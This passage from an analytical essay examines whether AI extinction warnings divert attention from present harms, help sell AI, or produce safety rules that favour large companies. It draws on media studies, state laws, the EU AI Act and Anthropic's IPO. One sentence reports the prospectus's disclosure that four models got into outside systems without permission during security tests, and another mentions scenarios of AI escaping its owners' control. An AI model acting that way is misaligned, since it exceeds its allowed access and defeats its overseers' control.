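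Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

These results make it hard to argue that reading about extinction stops people caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when the two subjects compete, because participants could give everything a high rating and didn't have to choose, as an editor must when filling a front page. The control group also read nothing, so the experiments didn't compare an extinction story with the article on present harms it might have displaced. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for following months of news. Most importantly, the accusation is mainly about legislators, newsrooms and funders, and nobody in the experiments had to decide which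 bill to draft or which project to fund.

### What newspapers cover

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles about negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into more than one category.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
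| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Societal risks therefore appeared seven times as often as existential ones, in a period that includes the pause letter and the 2023 statement. The last row offers some support for Lennard, because newspapers mentioned extinction about four times as often as environmental damage. The figures are approximate because Allaham and colleagues could not collect articles behind paywalls and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the rest. GPT-4o did so badly with some categories, including the one for structure and power, that they left those out.

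*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, used a different classification and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks together were the most common kind in six countries. It covers the same months and uses the same news database, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A single snapshot cannot show whether coverage of present harms fell after the warnings began. *Setting the AI Agenda*, a small Swedish study by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), is more useful for this. It examined 74 opinion pieces about AI, published in leading newspapers up to October 2023, and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. It shows no sign that the extinction letters of 2023 diverted Swedish commentators from those risks. For the United States, *Disappointment or hype?* by Vicsek and colleagues (2026) provides a baseline from the year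 before generative AI took off. Its 208 articles from three leading newspapers tended to stress everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. Repeating that study with articles from 2026 would be a good way to test whether that emphasis has changed.

If news coverage does draw attention away from present harms, enthusiasm about AI is more likely to be the cause than fear of it. The media-analysis firm CARMA examined 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that 57% of AI coverage was optimistic, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust*. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that Altman received 33% of that year's coverage of AI leaders and Amodei only 4%. A review of 30 earlier studies, described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, also found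 that coverage was mostly positive and had an economic slant.

None of these counts covers September 2026, when extinction dominated the news more than ever before. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) note in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that there is still little large-scale research on how people discuss AI, so it may be some time before anyone knows which other topics this coverage displaced.

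### What legislators work on

Few AI bills in American state legislatures concern extinction. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), 2.9% of bills are on frontier or foundation models and 5.4% are on AI safety, compared with 14.6% on government use of AI, 11.7% on automated and other high-risk decisions, 9.6% on employment and 8.8% on health.

The state laws passed in 2026 also lean towards present harms. By 1 July, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots and at least six with health insurers' use of AI. States had also passed 28 laws on data centres, many of which gave states more control over how the centres are built and run. Only Illinois was close to enacting a new safety law for frontier models, although California and New York had passed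 such laws in 2025.

Brennen describes a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection", with Colorado heavily cutting back its 2024 law. Discrimination is the kind of present harm that critics say extinction warnings push aside, but Brennen thinks federal pressure helped shape the year's laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a campaign against burdensome state AI rules and listed child safety and data centres among the subjects to be left alone. Both then attracted a lot of legislation. Some present harms seem to have displaced others, and fear of extinction seems to have played little part.

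Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) identified only one major federal law specifically about AI as of March 2026, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covered 684 documents from January 2020 to January 2026, both proposals and enacted measures. System security, robustness and governance failures received more attention than most socioeconomic and environmental harms. That fits the critics' complaint that present harms are neglected, but not their explanation that extinction warnings are the cause, because a document about secure software need not concern extinction. Dangers from many AI systems interacting, a more futuristic subject, also received little attention.

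*Regulating AI* (2026) found that state committees discussed AI's risks in far less depth than its benefits, and that the risks they did name included privacy, over-reliance and job losses.

Counting bills is flawed because a minor bill counts as much as one that occupies a legislature for months. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites critics who say that California's SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill Newsom vetoed, steered the American debate towards speculative threats. A bill can steer debate without becoming law. Counts of hearings, staff time or amendments would come closer to measuring the attention a bill takes from other subjects.

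### Did Europe change course after 2023?

AlgorithmWatch claims that extinction warnings have drawn attention away from present harms. It points to a September 2023 speech in which European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen echoed the extinction statement, and says that within months she was trying to weaken large parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

The vocabulary did change, and Bareis and colleagues also trace the speech's wording to the 2023 statement. But the law itself is harder to reconcile with the claim that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, six months after the speech. As Bruinsma and colleagues describe it, the Act restricts uses of AI according to whether their risk is minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. This approach is aimed at present harms, and lawmakers kept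 it when they added duties for makers of general-purpose models during the negotiations. Some of those duties concern very large-scale risks.

The EU did weaken protections later. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech. It would postpone duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment software, so AlgorithmWatch has a point about which protections were weakened. But the Commission defended the proposal as a way to simplify the rules and make European companies more competitive. Fear of falling behind economically explains the delay better than fear of extinction does.

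### Where the money goes

Critics have their best theoretical case on funding. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, sets it out. The paper is more careful than the tobacco article and says that long-term risks deserve serious attention too. It criticises a way of choosing priorities, common in effective altruism, in which a funder multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths. If the funder also counts everyone who might have lived in later centuries, the figure becomes so large that no present injustice can match it. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two outlooks cannot simply coexist, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

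Price defends a weaker principle that looks similar. He says that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This means taking even a small chance of extinction seriously, but it doesn't imply that a funder should ignore everything else. Price wants present harms and extinction risk addressed together, partly because decisions made about a technology now can limit later choices. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) worry about extinction but also argue for tackling present harms.

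A funder who weighs harms by their probability should ask what the next dollar would achieve, not how big the whole problem is. Once the best safety projects are funded, another dollar might do more good against discrimination. This argument is weaker against someone who counts trillions of future people, because even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would then outweigh almost anything.

Extinction warnings have not ended funding for work on present harms, though that funding might have grown faster without them. The available figures don't settle whether the warnings diverted money. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, with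 an emphasis on present harms, but they gave no timetable. Swoboda and colleagues report that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding.

Open Philanthropy's grants are also weak evidence of diversion, because a foundation that funds AI safety out of fear of extinction might not otherwise have funded audits of hiring software. Grants from foundations that supported work on bias before 2023 would be better evidence, because those foundations could have moved money from bias to extinction risk. A trade-off is more plausible within AI safety, where the same researchers and budgets could address either extinction risk or present harms. Loi and colleagues give the example of chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions, a present danger that they say can be neglected when much of the money for alignment goes to existential risk.

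## Do warnings of danger help sell AI?

Critics say that extinction warnings also help bring in the money that customers and investors pay AI companies, which is far more than AI safety receives in grants. Warnings could plausibly do this when they describe skills that buyers want, such as finding flaws in software. It is less plausible for warnings of extinction, which usually describe an AI that stops obeying its owner. The warnings have also caused the companies political trouble and may weaken their position in court.

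### From danger to profit

According to the marketing argument, a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and customers and investors pay for powerful products. The argument concludes that warnings raise a company's sales and valuation, which makes its founders richer because they own shares.

Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* made an early case that warnings of danger help sell AI: "The paranoia is the marketing". It quotes the journalist Brian Merchant's view that OpenAI gains most when everyone believes its product could remake or unmake the world. In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

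Two journalists, Newcomer and Dotan (2026), most clearly state the argument that warnings of danger help sell AI, though they reject the cynical conclusion that the warnings are insincere. In *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, they write that every company wants models so powerful that they "could crumble global security, create bioweapons, and build rogue superintelligence". They think Anthropic's message is good marketing because it is sincere, and that the company's support for regulation helps it hire and keep the best researchers.

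In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* (June 2026), the Georgetown computer scientist Cal Newport gave the name "doom trolling" to AI companies' warnings about their own technology. He considers only two possibilities. If the companies believe they might wipe out humanity, they should stop work at once and lobby to make others stop. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people for gain, perhaps to make their technology look more powerful before a share offering, or to attract engineers who already fear AI. He finds both possibilities monstrous. But a company can also believe a danger is real and use it to promote its business.

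In Amanpour and Company's interview *Doom Trolling* (2026), Newport says that Silicon Valley's culture explains the warnings better than any of these strategic motives do. He says the companies have terrified the whole country, which suggests to him that the warnings are not "some grand game of 4D chess".

### Which dangers are worth advertising

Customers want power that they control, so the claim that they pay for power is too simple. An arms maker can advertise how deadly its missiles are because the customer chooses the target, but no carmaker would advertise that its trucks catch fire. Newport makes the truck comparison, using Ford's F-150, to show how strange the AI companies' behaviour is. The comparison also counts against the argument that their warnings are marketing, since Ford would gain nothing from such an announcement.

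Some of AI's dangers are like the missile's. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software bugs. It shared the model with a few organisations so that they could fix their weaknesses. Any company worried about its own security would want that skill, and Newport writes that the episode strengthened Anthropic's brand as well as causing fear. He suspects a publicity stunt, because Anthropic released a version with guardrails in June and has not made clear why it couldn't have added them in April. But a company that was really worried would also have let organisations fix their weaknesses first.

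A 2023 article in the New Statesman offers Facebook as a precedent. After 2016, Mark Zuckerberg kept apologising for the company's part in the rise of populism, and his apologies encouraged people to believe that Facebook could decide elections. Advertisers want that kind of influence, so the danger he was apologising for could also attract customers. Facebook's earnings more than quadrupled, but the article doesn't show that the apologies caused any of this growth.

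Extinction scenarios mostly describe dangers that would put buyers off. In many of them, AI systems escape everyone's control, including that of the companies that bought them. A bank has no use for a model that might disobey it. At most, the warning might persuade the bank that a technology that could become so powerful must already be useful. But The Irish Times' *Using fear to sell AI is a bad idea* (2024) argued that constant talk of AI's power sets early users up for disappointment.

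Extinction warnings could also help sell AI by making a careful supplier more valuable. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, and that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways its main selling point. The blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes the pitch as saying that the product might kill you, so you should trust the people who understand it. This version of the argument is stronger because customers don't have to want a dangerous product, only to think that a rival's is more dangerous.

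Anthropic's caution has lost it business too. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to let them be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### The timing of Anthropic's share offering

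On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the documents a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. It was then valued at $965 billion. Days later, Bloomberg Law reports, the company published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its peers agreed and somebody could enforce the limits.

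Anthropic's leaders had issued warnings for years, so some were bound to fall near the filing, even if the order of events looks bad for the company. A critic would need to show that the warnings became more frequent or more dramatic when the company needed investors. Newport comes closest, saying in the interview that Altman and Amodei both backed away from their predictions of mass job losses around the time Anthropic and OpenAI started talking to bankers. He says the companies then talked more about superintelligence and AI that improves itself. If he is right, executives may well have adjusted their message with investors in mind, but they started by backing away from a frightening prediction.

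OpenAI had also filed initial paperwork for a share offering, but after Anthropic's report on self-improving AI, it published a cheerful plan that compared AI's benefits with those of electric lighting. The two companies took opposite approaches, so alarm can't have been the obvious way to please investors.

Anthropic did not choose the date of the year's most widely read warning, which came with Coxon's resignation. In early September, Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) put the planned offering at $2 trillion and said that marketing would begin in mid-October at the earliest. Coxon resigned a few days later. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made fun of the lawyers who would now have to list the end of civilisation among the risks to investors. Amodei then chose to publish his essay on pacing on 12 September, and critics can fairly question that timing.

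By mid-November Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.5–1.6 trillion (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*). It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day about 17% above the IPO price of $83 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI has put off its own offering until 2027.

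The warnings clearly did not scare investors away. It is much less clear that they attracted any, because investors may have been drawn by Anthropic's growing revenue. Barmann reports that the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as in the same months of 2025. It also lost $104 billion, though Stan attributes much of that to a one-off charge.

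Investors may not have needed public warnings to learn how powerful the technology was, because AI leaders may have told them directly. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the safety campaigner Max Tegmark, who accuses AI leaders of warning the public about self-improving AI while telling prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage".

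### Warnings that the law requires

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes its public offering to investors, became public on 26 October. It states that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes.

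The sentence is weak evidence of salesmanship, because American securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors who lose money can sue over a serious risk that the company left out, while adding another warning carries little legal risk. The State of AI, a website about the industry, contrasts the prospectus, for which Anthropic is legally liable to investors, with the company's earlier warnings, which it could make at little risk. But liability gives a company more reason to fear leaving out a risk than sounding too gloomy. Once its staff had talked publicly about extinction, Anthropic would have had reason to mention it even if the company privately thought the idea absurd.

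The legal duty doesn't fully explain the length of the risk section. Mills reports that it runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Ortutay counts 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Much of it covers ordinary matters such as scarce computing power and dependence on a few large customers. Some of the disclosures would make poor advertising. The company says that four of its models got into outside systems without permission during security tests, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also admits that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

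Salesmanship is easier to find in the founders' letter to prospective shareholders. The founders describe building AI as harnessing "cognition itself" and say that anything so powerful can be used for harm as well as good. This is the first step of the marketing argument, and it appears in a document meant to sell shares. Ortutay adds that Anthropic presents the share offering as a step towards reducing AI's dangers.

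### Telling marketing from candour

If warnings of danger help sell AI, a company's share price and orders should rise more after it issues a warning than those of rivals that didn't issue one. Economists test claims about share prices with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, subtract that expected movement from the actual movement on the day of the event, and check whether the remainder is unusually large.

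The New Statesman article has two anecdotes of this kind. Facebook's shares rose 4.5% when Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018. Shares in Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, rose 1.5% when Altman told senators in May 2023 that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Neither figure is adjusted for movements in the wider market. If the market had risen 1% on the day Altman testified and Microsoft usually moved in line with it, only half a percentage point would be left to explain. Investors may also have been relieved that the senators threatened nothing worse.

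Nobody can run this test on the warnings Anthropic made before its offering, because its shares had no public price until 19 November. The share prices of related companies are inconclusive. By Barmann's figures, Nvidia's value peaked on 9 October, a month after Coxon's post, and had fallen by about a third by 17 November. He mentions a crisis at Nvidia and wider investor anxiety about AI, either of which could hide any effect of the warnings.

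Orders are even harder to interpret, because a company may issue a warning together with a new model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and customers may be ordering because of the model rather than the warning. To separate the two effects, researchers could describe the same model to several hundred corporate buyers, add an extinction warning for half of them, and ask what each would pay. Newport's essay cites no evidence of this kind on prices or orders.

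The tobacco and nuclear industries, which AlgorithmWatch contrasts with AI, provide indirect evidence. Tobacco is a poor comparison because being more harmful doesn't make a cigarette better, whereas the abilities that make AI dangerous can also make it useful. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because a reactor's danger and usefulness come from the same reaction. The nuclear industry still chose to reassure people, which counts against the idea that advertising danger is good business.

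### What the warnings cost

Newport predicted in June that the companies' reports on the dangers of their models might be used against them in court. He cited a recent German ruling that held the operators of language models liable for the text their models produce. In November, Sanders welcomed a lawsuit by California that, according to his DMNews post, accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by knowingly building models without safeguards. Altman's years of public warnings would make it hard for the company to argue that it did not know of the danger.

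Officials have taken the warnings seriously in ways that hurt sales. When Anthropic released its guarded version of Mythos in June, the Trump administration cited national security and put the new models on an export-control list, which forced the company to disable access temporarily. Newport interprets this partly as the government objecting to Anthropic's earlier alarm. DMNews reports that after the prospectus appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei calling for a closer look at the risks before ordinary investors were exposed to them. Sacks had already demanded a halt to the offering until someone investigated Coxon's claims.

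The public has also become more hostile to AI, though extinction warnings are only one possible cause. Moneywise cites a Gallup study in which 48% of Generation Z workers thought the risks of AI at work outweighed its benefits, up 11 points in a year. Because the question concerned jobs, they may have been thinking about unemployment.

The marketing argument can still hold despite this damage, because the company that issues a warning shares the damage with its competitors. The State of AI argues that distrust spreads to every business trying to sell an AI feature. A company with a reputation for caution could therefore win customers from its rivals even as the industry became less popular. This makes the argument more convincing for Anthropic than for AI companies in general, although Anthropic also suffered some of the damage when the export controls in June applied to its own models.

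## How safety rules can protect large companies

A law can protect a company for longer than good publicity can, because competitors have to obey the law too. Many critics think extinction warnings concentrate power mainly by alarming politicians into writing safety rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Regulation has had this effect in other industries. Whether it does in AI depends on who pays to comply with each rule and who is exempt. The safety laws in California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, so they lend little support to the critics' argument, though the European Union's law lends it more.

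### What counts as regulatory capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. He argued that companies seek rules from the state instead of money because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, whereas control over who may enter the market keeps them out. Such a rule is called a barrier to entry. Stigler noted that America's aviation regulator had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since 1938. The number of licensed trucking firms had fallen for decades while freight grew, even though by then there were more than 5,000 applications a year.

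Stigler worked backwards from results like these to what lawmakers must have wanted. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture too easy to find. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Their own definition is stricter. In a case of capture, regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, by the intent and action of the industry itself. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

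- Say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to show that the claim is wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

An AI company would be engaging in capture, rather than ordinary lobbying, if it knowingly pressed for compulsory safety tests more elaborate than safety requires because its rivals couldn't afford them. If it asked for tests that were worth their cost to the public, and lawmakers agreed, it would simply have lobbied successfully. If lawmakers thought of the tests themselves and the expense happened to ruin some start-ups, the tests would be an accidental barrier to entry.

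Critics who call every safety rule that protects large companies "capture" are accusing somebody of intending that protection. The claim that extinction warnings concentrate power, whatever anyone's motives, requires only that the resulting rules happen to make it harder for smaller companies to compete. This claim is easier to establish, but it doesn't show that anyone did something wrong.

Applying the strict test also requires a judgment about whether AI is dangerous. Mandatory safety testing of models may be worth a large expense if it prevents a catastrophe, but not if the models are harmless, so people who disagree about the danger will disagree about whether the same rule serves the public. Even in simpler cases, the strict test is hard to pass. Carpenter and Moss think the old airline regulations probably come closest to passing it in America, but they say proof of the airlines' part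 in shaping them remains elusive.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. In "weak" capture, an industry has skewed a rule in its favour, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In "strong" capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. An industry can also capture policy by getting rules loosened or left unenforced, which they call "corrosive" capture. They say much of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this loosening, whereas Stigler and other mid-twentieth-century writers worried mostly about barriers to entry. People who oppose all AI regulation for fear of capture may be helping to bring about corrosive capture.

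### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how moral campaigners and profit-seekers end up on the same side. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he observed that people often look to regulation for relief instead of wanting relief from it. Some airline executives, for example, missed the uniform fares that regulators used to impose. The title refers to American laws against selling alcohol. As the Independent Institute explains, Baptists supported these laws because they thought alcohol was evil, and bootleggers supported them because they earned more from illegal sales when legal sellers had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also suited the bootleggers.

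In *AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the idea to warnings about AI. He argued that big technology companies would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023) protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He repeated the comparison with Prohibition on a podcast that July, according to Fortune (2023). The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, likewise casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

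The comparison explains how a sincere warning can help someone else's business, but it fits AI awkwardly because the same person can both give the warning and run the business that benefits. Amodei has feared AI since before he had a company, and a badly designed rule could now enrich that company.

Andreessen also has a financial interest. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups and would gain if they faced fewer rules, so he could be a "bootlegger" who profits from a campaign that libertarians, the "Baptists", support on principle. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) names him among the business figures whose accusations of regulatory capture "seem to serve their own interests". It also reports that his firm announced in 2023 that it would donate to political candidates who shared its opposition to regulation.

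The details of a proposed rule are a better way to tell bootleggers from Baptists. A bootlegger wants the rule to burden small competitors, while a Baptist wants it to burden whoever is dangerous. Large companies that ask lawmakers to exempt small ones are not acting like bootleggers, at least on that point.

### Who pays, and who stays out

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, are hostile to the companies' warnings and think alarm can entrench existing power. But they say only that licences, compute thresholds and expensive compliance procedures "may" favour established companies, depending on how the rules are designed.

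A licence is the strongest barrier because nobody may operate without one. The applicant must pay fees and, more importantly, wait for approval. An established company can sell its existing models while it waits, but a start-up with one product has nothing to sell. If the start-up spends $5 million a month on staff and computing, a six-month wait costs it $30 million before it has its first customer. In 2023, Altman recommended licensing for AI systems above a certain level of capability, though Fortune noted that he also said he opposed regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, called a licensing requirement a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*.

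At first, compute thresholds burden large companies rather than protecting them. Legal duties begin only when a developer uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model, so only the companies with the biggest budgets pay to comply. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said the idea of barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training ...", since anyone who can pay for the run can pay for the paperwork.

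But a fixed threshold can reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Developers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³). If the price of computing halved every two years, the same training run would cost a sixteenth as much after eight years, and far more companies could afford to cross the threshold. Lawmakers would have to raise it to keep the rule aimed at the largest developers.

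Fixed compliance costs can protect large companies because they take up a larger share of a small competitor's revenue. Suppose a rule costs every company $10 million a year for testing, audits and lawyers. That is 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million a year, but 0.1% for one that takes in $10 billion. If lawmakers exempt companies with revenues below $500 million, only the large company pays.

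| Annual revenue | Burden without an exemption | Burden with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption spares the smallest companies but leaves those just over the line at a disadvantage. Relative to revenue, their burden is 20 times that of the $10 billion company, and growing from $499 million to $501 million costs a company $10 million for $2 million of extra revenue. This hurts companies trying to become the giants' competitors. Still, 2% of revenue is unlikely to stop a company that is otherwise ready to compete, whereas 20% might. Companies may also pass some of the cost on to customers, including exempt start-ups that rent a large company's model.

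Liability, the duty to compensate people for damage, has effects that are harder to predict. If an AI system causes $1 billion of damage, a company worth $50 billion can pay in full. A company worth $20 million can pay only $20 million, so the victims bear the rest and the threat of a lawsuit deters the company less. Liability on its own therefore weighs more heavily on large companies. This changes if the law requires insurance, because a small company must then pay for the whole risk in advance, and an insurer may refuse to cover a newcomer with no safety record. A law that shields developers from lawsuits also benefits large companies most, because they have the most to lose.

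Limits on open-weight models may have the greatest effect on competition. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. A rule requiring every developer to be able to shut down its models would therefore ban open releases, even if it didn't mention them. It would first hurt the developers of those models, then the businesses that use them for little or no money and would have to pay for access to a closed model instead. Companies that sell that access would gain customers.

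Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they didn't want to compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Max Tegmark, a supporter of the pause letter, of risking a "catastrophe" by holding up progress. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was more careful, telling TheWrap that people who fear AI could be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms" by supporting rules that only the biggest could afford to follow.

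On the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that industry leaders had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". They likened AI to fire and distrusted people who wanted both to profit from bringing it to the public and to be "trusted as the firefighters". They still wanted institutions that could reduce today's risks and prepare for new ones, so they weren't objecting to safety rules in general. They didn't say which of the leaders' proposals would cement their power, but the licence is the most obvious candidate.

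The open-source case pits small companies against large ones less clearly than it seems to. LeCun's employer was one of the world's richest companies and had its own reasons to want open releases. Running a large open-weight model also takes a lot of computing power, so a start-up may get the model for free but still have to pay to run it. But it can at least choose where to rent computers, and it can adapt the model without asking the developer.

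### Where the laws draw the line

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 places its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Smaller developers of these models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. New York's legislature first chose a test based on spending more than $100 million on computing, but later amendments brought the law close to California's.

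The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

| Law | Training computation | Revenue | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million | No separate exemption |
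| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Above 10²⁶ operations | Main duties only above $500 million | No separate exemption |
| EU, AI Act | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No minimum | Less paperwork for free and open-source models, unless they pose a systemic risk |

The model with 400 billion parameters falls between the two thresholds. If a start-up with revenues of $50 million built it, the full European duties would apply, but neither American law would. Complying with those duties would use a fifth of the start-up's revenue at the hypothetical cost of $10 million. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, which could reduce the real cost. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model.

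Revenue is also an imperfect measure of a company's size. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would be exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties, even if it built the most capable model in the world. This exemption is good for competition but odd for a safety law, because a model isn't less dangerous just because its owner has few customers.

A threshold based on computation goes out of date too. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and Luccioni and LaCroix say this made the order outdated almost as soon as he issued it. California and New York adopted the same threshold two years later.

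The European law did not simply favor the largest companies, however. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken it by raising its compute threshold, so that it covered fewer models, and by widening its exemption for open source. Two experts separately mentioned the French start-up Mistral. Cédric O, a former minister, lobbied on its behalf for a provision that would have exempted it. Stigler noticed a similar pattern among oil companies. When the American government restricted oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Exemptions for small AI companies may likewise result as much from politics as from concern for fairness.

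### What rules did to competition elsewhere

The economist Sam Peltzman, who broadly shares Stigler's outlook, gives two American examples of useful rules that hurt small firms (summarised in Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies bear that cost much more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Neither example shows the rules were a mistake, since people also value safe drugs and solvent banks.

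The best measurements come from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained in relative terms. These overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers.

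The law had a more lasting effect on apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones.

These studies are good evidence that a rule can favour large companies unintentionally, since the GDPR was meant to protect privacy. They are weaker evidence of what AI safety laws will do, because the GDPR applies to companies of every size, from solo app developers to Google, while the American AI laws exempt nearly everyone. Like the GDPR, the European AI Act has no minimum revenue, but few small companies train models large enough to reach its threshold.

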